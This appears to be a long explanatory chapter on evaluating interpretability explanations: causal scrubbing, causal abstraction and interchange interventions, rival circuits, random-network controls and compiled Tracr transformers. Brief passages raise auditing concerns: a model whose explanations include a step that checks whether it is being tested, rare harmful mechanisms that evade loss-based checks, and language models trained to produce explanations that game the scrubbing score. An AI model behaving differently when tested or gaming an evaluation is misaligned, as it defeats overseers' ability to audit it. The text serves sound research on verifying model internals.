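The usual measure of performance is loss, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the right answer. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. It is 0.11 when the model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and 4.6 when it gives 1%.

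Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an early draft by the same team, define the score as

loss recovered = (L(random) − L(scrubbed)) / (L(random) − L(model))

L(model) is the ordinary loss, and L(scrubbed) is the loss after all the swaps. L(random) is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs, which makes them unrelated to the model's outputs. The score is 100% if scrubbing leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if scrubbing raises it to L(random). The score can be negative or exceed 100%, and Chan and colleagues warn that it is not very meaningful as a fraction.

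The score doesn't measure how much a hypothesis explains. A hypothesis that allows no swaps scores 100% because it leaves the model unchanged. A hypothesis explains much of the model's behavior only if it allows many swaps and the model still performs well after them.

### The parenthesis checker

The first experiment used a small transformer that classifies sequences of up to 40 parentheses as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". Earlier manual analysis had suggested that the model uses an algorithm with two tests. The first checks that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds. The second goes from right to left, adding one for each closing parenthesis and subtracting one for each opening one, and checks that the total never falls below zero.

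The researchers turned this account into three claims:

- Claim 1 is about the output. Two heads report the result of the counting test, and a third reports whether the running total stayed at zero or above.
- Claim 2 is about how the two counting heads get their information. They read it at the position of the first parenthesis, where an earlier head has recorded the proportion of opening parentheses.
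- Claim 3 is about the remaining head. It depends on whether the running total is below zero at each position in the sequence.

The model's own loss was 0.0003, and shuffling the answers raised it to 4.30.

| Claims tested | Loss after scrubbing | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% |

The last figure is (4.30 − 1.22) / (4.30 − 0.0003) = 0.72. Redwood Research concluded that the claims were reasonably accurate but subtly wrong in several ways.

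A loss of 1.22 is worse than the loss from ignoring the sequence altogether, even though the result may sound fairly good. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, so always assigning a 26% probability to "balanced" would give a loss of 0.57, which the formula would convert to 87% recovered. A constant guess scores this well because the formula's 0% mark is an extremely high loss. That mark comes from shuffling the model's answers, which produces many confident mistakes because this model is almost always confident.

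The scrubbed model is just as confident as the original, and its mistakes add just as much to the loss. It does better on accuracy, classifying 82% of sequences correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The researchers expected, but did not show, that adjusting the scrubbed model's confidence would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess. The 72% is therefore evidence that the hypothesis captures some of the model's computation, but it does not mean that the hypothesis explains 72% of it.

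### Why more specific claims score lower

Claim 1 doesn't specify how each head gets its information, so the algorithm takes a head's activation from a single other input. Claims 2 and 3 specify where the information comes from, which allows further swaps in earlier layers. With all three claims, a single run could combine activations from up to 51 different inputs. This gives every imperfection in the description more chances to cause a wrong answer, and the errors accumulate. The loss for all three claims, 1.22, is close to the sum of 0.53 and 0.68.

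Claim 3 is especially sensitive to small errors because the head it describes responds to a problem at any position. In an invented example where each of 40 replacements has a 2% chance of triggering a false warning, the chance of at least one false warning is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. An early version of the claim shows the same pattern. Its loss was 0.97 overall but 3.61 on balanced sequences, where any warning is a mistake. Balanced sequences were about a quarter of the data, so they accounted for nearly all of the loss.

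The added detail may therefore be mostly right even if it lowers the score. But the drop suggests that the added claims do not describe exactly what the model does, because if they did, the extra swaps would leave the loss almost unchanged.

### Induction in a two-layer model

The second experiment tested a well-known explanation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", these heads raise the probability of "Potter". An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then copies a value from the positions that match.

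Under the simple hypothesis, the query depends only on the current token, "Harry". The key at "Potter" depends only on the previous token, which a first-layer head has recorded at that position. The value depends only on the token "Potter".

Redwood Research tested this story on a language model with two layers of attention heads and no neuron blocks. The data came from web text, restricted to places where induction was likely to help. The simple story recovered only 35% of the loss. The researchers then revised it in three ways:

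- The head could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one when deciding where to attend.
- The query and value could also depend on what the first layer had computed from the token at their own position.
- Three heads in the first layer, which attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, got a description of their own. Under it, the important part of their output is what they would produce if they attended only to the current position.

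With these changes, the hypothesis recovered 86%.

The 35% result is more informative. Most of the performance disappears when the head receives only the information in the simple hypothesis, so that hypothesis leaves out something important. The increase to 86% is harder to interpret because the first two revisions let more information through, and a looser hypothesis would normally score higher whether or not it described the model well. The third revision makes a more definite claim, which restricts what the rest of those heads' output can contribute. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* acknowledges that its final hypotheses are neither fully specific nor fully understandable to people.

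### False hypotheses that pass

Causal scrubbing can fail to reject a false hypothesis, and Redwood Research does not claim otherwise. The method can't distinguish two features that always coincide in the data, because they allow the same swaps. In ordinary indirect object identification (IOI) sentences, for example, "the person who is not the giver" and "the name that occurs only once" pick out the same name, so a hypothesis about an attention head would score the same with either description.

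Features that usually coincide cause a milder version of the problem. The researchers first described the two counting heads in the parenthesis checker as testing only for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, which recovered 88%. Adding the condition that the sequence must start with an opening parenthesis raised this to 93%. They could not have known from the 88% alone that the first description was missing a condition.

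Causal scrubbing also needs suitable inputs to swap. A hypothesis might concern texts in which a certain first name occurs at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a certain surname at three other positions. A huge collection of web text may contain only one such document. The algorithm would then replace an activation with itself, and the hypothesis would pass without a real test. Continuous features raise a similar difficulty, because the method swaps activations only if the feature values are exactly equal. It would not swap 0.50 with 0.51, although most researchers would treat them as equivalent. The team experimented with a version that allows approximate matches but did not settle how it should work.

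As with ablated circuits, a hypothesis can score too well because it omits parts that hurt performance. A model may have a useful rule of thumb and a second circuit that suppresses the rule when it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, the inhibiting circuit only hurts performance. Suppose the rule adds 3 to the logit difference, the inhibiting circuit subtracts 1, and an undiscovered mechanism adds 1. The full model then has a logit difference of 3. Under a hypothesis that mentions only the rule, the algorithm fills the other two components with activations from random inputs, and their contributions average zero. The scrubbed model also has a logit difference of 3, so the hypothesis looks complete despite missing two of the three mechanisms. Redwood Research gives IOI's Negative Name Mover Heads as a real example of inhibition.

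Scrubbing can also reduce noise. If two components always add the same random error of +1 or −1, their combined error is +2 or −2, and its average square is 4. Taking the components' values from separate inputs makes the errors cancel half the time, so the average square falls to 2. A hypothesis that omits the link between the two components is then credited with an improvement that the real model does not have.

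Because loss recovered compares averages, mistakes on different inputs can also cancel. In the toy example, suppose A checks whether the first number is above 6. The network then answers (8, 0, 4) correctly and (5, 0, 4) incorrectly. Under the hypothesis that A checks for numbers above 3, A's activations on these two inputs are interchangeable. Swapping them makes the first answer wrong and the second right, and the average loss stays the same.

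The most troubling example is a game that the researchers designed so that a false hypothesis would do well. The model has to guess one bit of a scrambled number, which it cannot work out. In easy mode, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" earns nothing. The model guesses in easy mode, averaging 0.5 points, and answers "I don't know" in hard mode. If the modes are equally common, it averages 0.25 points overall.

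Under the false hypothesis that the model gives the correct answer in hard mode, a hard question whose answer is 1 is interchangeable with an easy question on which the model guesses 1. Half of the replacements for hard questions come from easy mode, and each of them supplies the correct answer. The average score in hard mode rises from 0 to 5 points. In easy mode, it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 because some guesses become "I don't know". The overall average is about 2.6, more than ten times the model's real score.

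The hypothesis scores well because its author used the right answers to choose the swaps. A score far above 100% might make a reader suspicious, but someone could tune such a hypothesis to score near 100%. Redwood Research suggested training language models to produce explanations that score highly on causal scrubbing, but such training could reward tricks like this one as much as accurate descriptions.

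### An adversary

The team's proposed remedy is to let an adversary add detail to a hypothesis before anyone accepts it. The adversary looks for whatever addition changes the scrubbed score most. A swap is then allowed only if it is harmless under both the original hypothesis and the addition. (The added detail here is a mechanism that the hypothesis omitted, so it reduces the number of swaps. In the parenthesis checker, the added detail said more precisely what a component depends on, which increased it.)

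In the example with the inhibiting circuit, the adversary could add that circuit, which would lower the scrubbed logit difference from 3 to 2 and expose the gap. In the guessing game, the adversary could add that the output depends on the mode. Hard questions would then exchange activations only with other hard questions, the model would output "I don't know" for all of them, and the average would return to 0.25.

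This division of labour is promising because the adversary doesn't need to be honest or understand the model. Its suggestions count only if they change a measured score, so a language model could make them without anyone having to trust its opinion. But an unsuccessful search does not prove that a hypothesis is complete, because the adversary may have missed an addition that would have changed the score. This is more likely if the adversary shares the explainer's blind spots.

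Chan and colleagues call the freedom to redraw the model graph one of the biggest theoretical problems with causal scrubbing, and the problem remains unsolved. Researchers can redraw the graph in any way that preserves its outputs, for example by splitting one layer into separate heads or splitting an activation into a chosen direction and a remainder. This lets them express many kinds of claims, but it also allows useless redrawings, such as replacing the whole network with a table of its inputs and outputs. If the adversary's graph divides the model differently from the original one, there may be no way to combine the two hypotheses. Chan and colleagues also expected that explanations that survived this process would often be too complicated for people to understand.

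### Why few researchers adopted it

A few months after causal scrubbing was published, Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, wrote of its scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%, but he couldn't tell whether explanations with the lower scores the team was getting were useful or so incomplete as to be worthless. He suggested judging an explanation by what people can do with it, such as finding inputs that make the model fail.

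Shlegeris later reviewed the project in the comments on Redwood Research's post. He still considered loss recovered by far the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation accounts for. He thought the project's main contribution was negative, in that it showed that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had described and helped persuade Redwood to abandon interpretability within months. He said that nobody had yet produced very faithful explanations of models other than toys, and he expected that nobody ever would. If he is right, better measures of faithfulness have little value, and researchers working with a model's internals should test whether their techniques improve performance on some practical task.

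Shlegeris gave three reasons why so few others took up the method. It is a nuisance to implement. It makes explanations look bad, deservedly in his view, so researchers have little incentive to use it. And researchers in the field care less than they should about whether their explanations are faithful. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) partly supports the last point, reporting that most interpretability studies still evaluate their findings with ad hoc methods.

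Causal scrubbing has been applied to the IOI circuit, a widely cited explanation. Variengien, who had helped find the circuit, tested it while working at Redwood. In his first experiment, the circuit's heads received the correct sentence, separately for queries, keys, values and positions, and all other heads received a sentence with the same wording but random names. He left the neuron blocks on the circuit's paths intact because the original analysis had not covered them. Shlegeris called the team's results on IOI mediocre.

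Lawrence Chan, who had also worked on causal scrubbing, agreed with much of the review but thought it understated the method's influence. He had written his own version to check published explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), and those explanations held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. Chan also accepted that researchers were put off by a measure that repeatedly showed their explanations to be unfaithful.

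His examples show that causal scrubbing can confirm an explanation as well as reject one. But they all involve toy or very small models, so they don't contradict Shlegeris's forecast. That forecast goes well beyond the evidence from Redwood's experiments, which covered a few behaviours in small networks. It also concerns explanations that people can fully understand. When another commenter asked about circuits in which researchers only identify the parts that matter, without describing them, a colleague of Shlegeris replied that the forecast didn't cover these and that he had no strong opinion on them.

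Causal scrubbing's ideas have had more influence than its algorithm. They inspired ACDC, one of the best-known methods for finding circuits automatically. ACDC removes connections that seem unimportant and does not require a hypothesis about what the remaining parts represent. Swaps between equivalent inputs are also central to causal abstraction, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides a general theory of it. Causal scrubbing remains a demanding standard for newer work. Circuits from weight-sparse transformers, which are trained with most of their connections set to zero, fall short of it.

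### The remaining judgments

Causal scrubbing measures a score for a formal hypothesis without relying on anyone's judgment. But someone still has to write the formal hypothesis, and an explanation in words can usually be formalized in several ways. For example, "these components don't matter" leaves open whether to draw their replacements from one random input or from several, and the choice can change the score.

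Such details can affect the score. The early version of claim 3 about the parenthesis checker recovered 77%. It assumed that the head which computes the proportion of opening parentheses attends only to later positions. The researchers noticed that the head also pays some attention to earlier positions, and correcting the description raised the score to 84%.

A different change to the early version also gave 84%. The researchers split the activation at each position into parts and drew each part from a separate input. This made the hypothesis more specific, so they expected a lower score. They decided the increase was not a real improvement, because mixing parts from several inputs had probably diluted signals that the hypothesis omitted. An adversary could have insisted on drawing the parts together, which would have brought the score back to 77%. The two hypotheses had the same score, and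 the researchers could tell which was better only because they understood the experiment.

The link between the formal hypothesis and its description in words also needs checking. The algorithm uses a function that returns a value for each input, not the phrase "the running total is below zero". If a language model writes both the function and the phrase, a high score supports only the function. A person can compare the two in a case this simple, but the comparison would be much harder for a feature such as "the user is testing me", which has no obvious formula. If a language model decided which inputs have that feature, the choice of swaps would again depend on its judgment.

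The choice of test data limits every conclusion drawn from causal scrubbing. The parenthesis checker's training data included sequences designed to fool similar models, but the researchers tested their hypotheses only on random sequences, where the model was right 99.99% of the time. Few of those sequences passed the counting test and failed the other test, so some errors in the description would rarely have affected the score. The induction experiment likewise provides little evidence about what the same heads do in texts where induction is not useful.

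Finally, someone has to decide what score is high enough. Statistical tests can help by comparing a result with a suitable reference. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes several tests for circuits, including one for whether a circuit contains unnecessary parts. It reports that removing 20% of the connections from two published circuits had little effect on how well they matched the model. For causal scrubbing, a natural comparison would be with other hypotheses that allow a similar number of swaps, since recovering 72% is stronger evidence if most of those hypotheses recover 10% than if most recover 70%.

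Even if a hypothesis scored clearly higher than such alternatives, that would not establish what score is enough for a safety decision. If a harmful mechanism operates on one input in 1,000, leaving it out of the hypothesis barely affects the average loss. To detect the omission, an auditor would need data in which the mechanism operates often enough to change that average noticeably, and would have to suspect the mechanism exists before collecting the data.

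## Rival explanations that pass the same test

Causal scrubbing checks whether a model still performs well after activation swaps that an explanation treats as harmless. Causal abstraction also tests swaps that should change the output, and the new output must match the explanation's prediction. This makes it harder for a false explanation to pass by luck, but explanations that contradict one another can still all get perfect scores.

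### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction relates a network to an algorithm that a person can follow. A researcher aligns each of the algorithm's intermediate variables with some part of the network's activations.

Suppose that a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and that the proposed algorithm is

S = a + b, then output = S + c

The researcher chooses a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 7). In the algorithm, S is 3 on the base and 9 on the source. Putting the source's S into the base calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then copies the activation aligned with S from the network's run on the source into its run on the base. If the network also outputs 12, the two agree. This is activation patching with a prediction attached, and researchers call it an interchange intervention. Over many pairs of inputs, the score is

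interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) = swaps after which the two outputs agree / all swaps

No judge has to interpret the result, because the outputs are either equal or not.

A rival algorithm might add b and c first. For the same pair of inputs, it predicts 1 + (5 + 7) = 13. The table shows tests of both algorithms on two invented networks. One has hidden units for a + b and for c. The other copies all three numbers into separate units and adds them in a single step.

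| Hidden units | Algorithm | Units swapped | Algorithm's output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b; c | Adds a and b first | a + b | 12 | 12 |
| a + b; c | Adds b and c first | a + b | 13 | 12 |
| a; b; c | Adds a and b first | a and b | 12 | 12 |
| a; b; c | Adds b and c first | b and c | 13 | 13 |

The test works well on the network with two units. If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, the wrong algorithm gets an IIA of only 6.7% with this alignment, all from coincidences. On the network with three units, both algorithms score 100%, although the network never computes either intermediate sum. The scores correctly show that the output depends on a and b only through their sum, but they don't show that the network adds a and b first.

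### Alignment maps

Networks often spread a variable over many units, so swapping whole units would not isolate it. Researchers therefore transform the activation before making the swap:

1. They record one layer's activation on the base and on the source.
2. They apply an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites each activation as a new list of numbers of the same length.
3. In the base's list, they replace the entries assigned to the variable with the source's entries.
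4. They apply the map in reverse and let the network finish its run.

Distributed alignment search trains the map to make the network's outputs after each swap agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers then measure IIA on new swaps. The map is usually linear, which here means that it only changes the axes along which researchers read the activation. This choice reflects the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode features as directions in their activations. The definition of causal abstraction also allows other maps.

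### Matching almost any network to almost any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped the linear restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that, given five assumptions, any network perfectly matches any algorithm for the same task under some alignment map.

| Assumption | How realistic it is |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is endless | True of text |
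| No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer | Almost certain for a transformer with random weights, if its arithmetic is exact |
| At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output | Can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every output |
| The network has room to line up with the algorithm's steps in the right order | Likely for most reasonable algorithms and large networks |
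| The network solves the task | Usually true of networks that researchers choose to explain |

The assumptions let the map carry out the algorithm itself. Since each activation belongs to only one input, the map can identify the input and look up its value of S. After a swap, some activation leads to the output the algorithm predicts, and the reversed map can supply it. Whatever method the network really uses, it only needs to keep a record of its input and have a way of producing each answer.

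The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find one, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to output "true" if the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, IIA for two of the candidate algorithms dropped substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept the variables. With a non-linear map, the drop disappeared. A flexible enough map also reached more than 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

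They then tested IOI on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, and it outputs the name that has occurred only once. Only the two larger models learned the task. Before training, when the weights were still random, non-linear maps gave a perfect match at every model size. In the largest model, the most complex map came close to 100% at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

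A random network that can't do the task is not carrying out an algorithm for it, so these scores must come from the map. The experiments also go further than the theorem, which assumes the network solves the task. The one exception was an algorithm that only stores the first of the four items. It stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for this algorithm, because the network seemed to retain the item.

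### Restricting the map

One possible fix is to allow only linear maps. On the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose with the model's own performance during training, as it should in a good test. Sutter and colleagues say that this result inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't justify the inclination formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so they too may learn part of the task.

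The restriction to linear maps needs a justification from outside the test. One is that attention heads and neurons begin by multiplying their inputs by fixed weights, so they can read a direction without further computation. Another is that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. The lack of known cases is fairly weak evidence, because most searches have used linear maps, which would miss such variables. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear features.

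Even a linear map can find a variable that the network doesn't use. Suppose one hidden unit holds the total, a + b + c, which is copied to the output, and a second holds a + b − c, which no later step uses. On (1, 2, 3) the units hold 6 and 0, and on (4, 5, 7) they hold 16 and 2. Half the sum of the two units is a + b, and half their difference is c. Changing the half-sum from 3 to 9 while keeping the half-difference at 3 sets the units to 12 and 6. The network then outputs 12, as the algorithm predicts, and every other swap succeeds too. Yet the network has already computed the total by this layer, and no later step uses a + b.

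*Parasite Features* (2026) describes when linear maps can connect causally unrelated features and so imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one experiment, a more flexible linear map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper notes that the real variable may still exist elsewhere in the model, perhaps in a non-linear form. It therefore recommends using harder tasks, and trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail, even though such maps raise the risk of finding false variables.

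### Testing the map on new inputs

Another reply is to keep the flexible map but require it to work on inputs unlike those used to train it. The perfect map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a trained map will generalise. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on IOI sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, IIA was low.

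The near-perfect scores on random networks also came from test data that the maps had not seen, but this data resembled the training data, so ordinary held-out data would not have exposed the problem. A researcher has to guess what the map might have memorised, in this case the names, and change that in the test inputs. Low IIA on the new inputs shows that this map doesn't support a general claim, but another map might.

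*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three further precautions:

- assign each variable of the algorithm its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap;
- check that the parts the map ignores have no causal influence;
- swap several variables at once, because variables can interact in ways that single swaps don't reveal.

The paper says these checks reduce the problem of contrived maps but don't eliminate it. The three-unit adding network would pass all of them under either algorithm.

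### Counting the rivals

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations would pass the test without elaborate maps. Borrowing a term from statistics, they called an explanation identifiable if it is the only candidate that meets the criteria. They counted the candidates in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units each. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", then accepts either.

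They searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found 45,543 readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit. In the algorithm-first search, they took two XOR algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched the intermediate variables with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such alignments, including some for each algorithm.

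Most of these explanations are incompatible because they describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail but differ on which algorithm the network uses or where in the network it runs. Méloux and colleagues did not count an explanation again after relabeling 0 as 1.

The number of rivals grew quickly in larger networks trained on single logic gates.

| Search | Median with 2 units per hidden layer | Median with 5 units per hidden layer |
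|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of these networks had exactly one minimal alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to language models. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This suggests that many rivals depend on spare capacity, and a model with many tasks might have less of it. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

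*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It searched a language model for subnetworks that do the same task while sharing few components, and found two that each perform IOI perfectly. The paper argues that such alternatives are active during normal operation, unlike the Backup Name Mover Heads. If so, the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small may also be one of several.

### Networks with nothing to find

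In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some looked significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this experiment and recommends testing interpretability methods in a similar way, by applying them to networks that can't contain the mechanism they are meant to find. Heap and colleagues used this kind of control when they compared trained and random transformers.

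The paper turns the control into a statistical test. Researchers run the whole method on the real network and on B networks with random weights, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

A small p means that a random network would rarely match the real score. If none of 20 random networks matches it, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If two do, p rises to 3/21, or about 0.14.

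The paper applied this test to linear probes in BERT, an older language model. Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer. But the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomly reinitialised versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random versions only in the middle layers.

The other layers may still contain the information, since the words themselves carry much of it and random layers preserve some of it. The test separates what the trained network added from what was already in its input. In Pythia-160M, for example, a probe could predict the locations of places fairly well from the embeddings alone. Random layers made the predictions worse, while the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

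The choice of control determines what a low p-value rules out. Randomising every weight tests whether the result requires training. Randomising everything except the trained embeddings tests whether it requires anything beyond those embeddings, and using a partly trained network tests whether it appears only late in training. None of these controls can show which of two explanations of the same trained network is correct. All 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network would remain even if a random network never had any.

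### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues took their controls from inside the model. They tested six published circuits, two of which came from programs compiled into transformers. Three of their tests were deliberately strict:

- Equivalence asks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often.
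- Independence asks whether removing the circuit leaves a remainder whose scores are unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality asks whether each connection matters more than connections from a random path added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
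| Completing Python documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Predicting a later year, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no clear evidence against the circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

A more lenient test compared each circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random subnetworks. The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random subnetworks containing 90% of the model's connections. Their faithfulness is therefore not due to chance, although they failed all three strict tests. About half of the later-year circuit's connections were unnecessary, since removing them did not make it less faithful.

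Testing necessity was harder. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from an altered prompt, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they used zeros instead. They concluded that the damage caused by removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

### Variation between samples and between comparisons

A circuit also depends on the prompts used to find it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll, and notes that researchers seldom report its uncertainty. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examined this uncertainty for a leading automatic method and separated three kinds of variation:

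- The circuit changes with a new batch of prompts of the same type. A modified search method reduced this substantially.
- The circuit changes when the prompts are reworded. The paper attributes this to the model, which tends to use different circuits for different wordings.
- A circuit that is faithful on average does badly on some individual prompts. The paper considers this mostly harmless, because the worst scores often result from how the measure is defined.

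More data of the same type would help with new batches but not with reworded prompts. If the model uses a different circuit for each wording, there may be no single circuit for the task.

Comparing two circuits involves further choices. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary network with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. To test whether the two shared a circuit, they listed the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was 0.666, or about eight heads in common.

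However, many heads had exactly the same score, and the software broke ties by taking heads in the order it listed them, so it tended to pick the same heads in both networks. When Sheng and Fu kept the same networks, circuits and scores but broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or roughly one shared head in every two comparisons. Overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected from a random baseline.

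A high overlap can mean little without a baseline. Repeated extractions from a single network overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but for the sparse network, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

Other conclusions were stable. Sheng and Fu compared networks that started reinforcement learning from different points, and ranked these conditions by circuit size. For each type of circuit, the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented attention differently. Their data therefore support claims about relative size better than the claim that two networks share a circuit. Sheng and Fu ask researchers to report the extraction rule, the threshold, the treatment of ties and a random baseline.

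### Choosing among the survivors

These controls eliminate some explanations, but several may remain. Scientists often prefer the simplest one, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. In their experiments, more than one explanation remained even after they applied a simplicity criterion.

Preferring the simplest explanation can also lead to the wrong one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network in which A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Either A or B alone reproduces the network's behaviour when everything else is set to zero. These two circuits are tied as the simplest, but each leaves out half of the mechanism.

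Interventions distinguish between the explanations. On an input of 0, setting A to 1 makes the network output 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that mentions only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both. The paper proves that if at least one explanation answers every question exactly, adding questions never increases the number of explanations that do. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidates.

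Predicting held-out behaviour helps only if the candidate explanations make different predictions. The perfect XOR circuits agree on all four possible inputs. For a language model, a new wording or an unusual name might separate explanations that agree on the original prompts. A language model could suggest such cases, or interventions like setting A to 1, because the measured output would decide between the explanations.

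If a language model were asked which surviving explanation is most plausible, its judgment would be the only evidence for choosing that explanation over the others, because they all have the same score. The model might pick the explanation that most resembles published work, as Claude and GPT-5 could have done for IOI. A reader who saw only the chosen explanation and its IIA of 100% would not know that others had scored just as well.

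A similar choice can happen before any test, when someone decides which algorithms to try. Méloux and colleagues point out that no systematic method exists for making this decision. They listed 56 ways of building XOR from simple logic gates, but in their main example they aligned only two with the network. If an explainer proposes a single algorithm and it passes, we don't learn how many others would also have passed.

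Some purposes don't require choosing between rival explanations. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but predict the same results, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of networks might likewise coexist if they are useful for prediction or control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the surviving explanations. An auditor could then rely on whatever they have in common. For instance, if every surviving explanation of a refusal involves the same component, the auditor can investigate that component without knowing which explanation is right. But if only some include a step that checks for signs that the model is being tested, the auditor needs an experiment for which the explanations predict different results.

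## Networks with planted circuits

Researchers can test an interpretability method on a network they built around an algorithm they chose. Because they know which circuit they planted, they can compare it with the one the method finds. They have no such answer key for GPT-2 small, so when several explanations of it pass the same test, they can't look up which one is right.

### Compiling a program into weights

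In *Tracr* (2023), Lindner, Kramár and colleagues presented a compiler that turns readable programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Some operations process each token separately, as an MLP layer does. Others select positions for each token and average a value over them, as an attention head does.

One short program calculates, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x":

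1. is_x is 1 if the token is "x" and 0 otherwise.
2. prevs selects the current position and all earlier ones.
3. frac_prevs is the average of is_x over the positions in prevs.

On the text "xacx", the program computes these values:

| Variable | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The compiler builds a graph of the program's steps and computes every value each step could produce. It then translates each step into a neuron block or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts. Finally, it arranges the parts in layers and writes out the weights. Each variable gets its own entries in the list of numbers the network keeps for each token.

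For this program, the list has 14 entries. Twelve describe the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. The network alternates two attention blocks with two neuron blocks, starting with attention. The first neuron block computes is_x, the second attention block computes frac_prevs, and the other two blocks do nothing. Lindner and colleagues therefore know the mechanism before anyone runs an experiment. Even so, listing the circuit's connections requires choosing a convention. Miller and colleagues' tiny transformer performs the same task, and which circuit was correct depended on the type of ablation.

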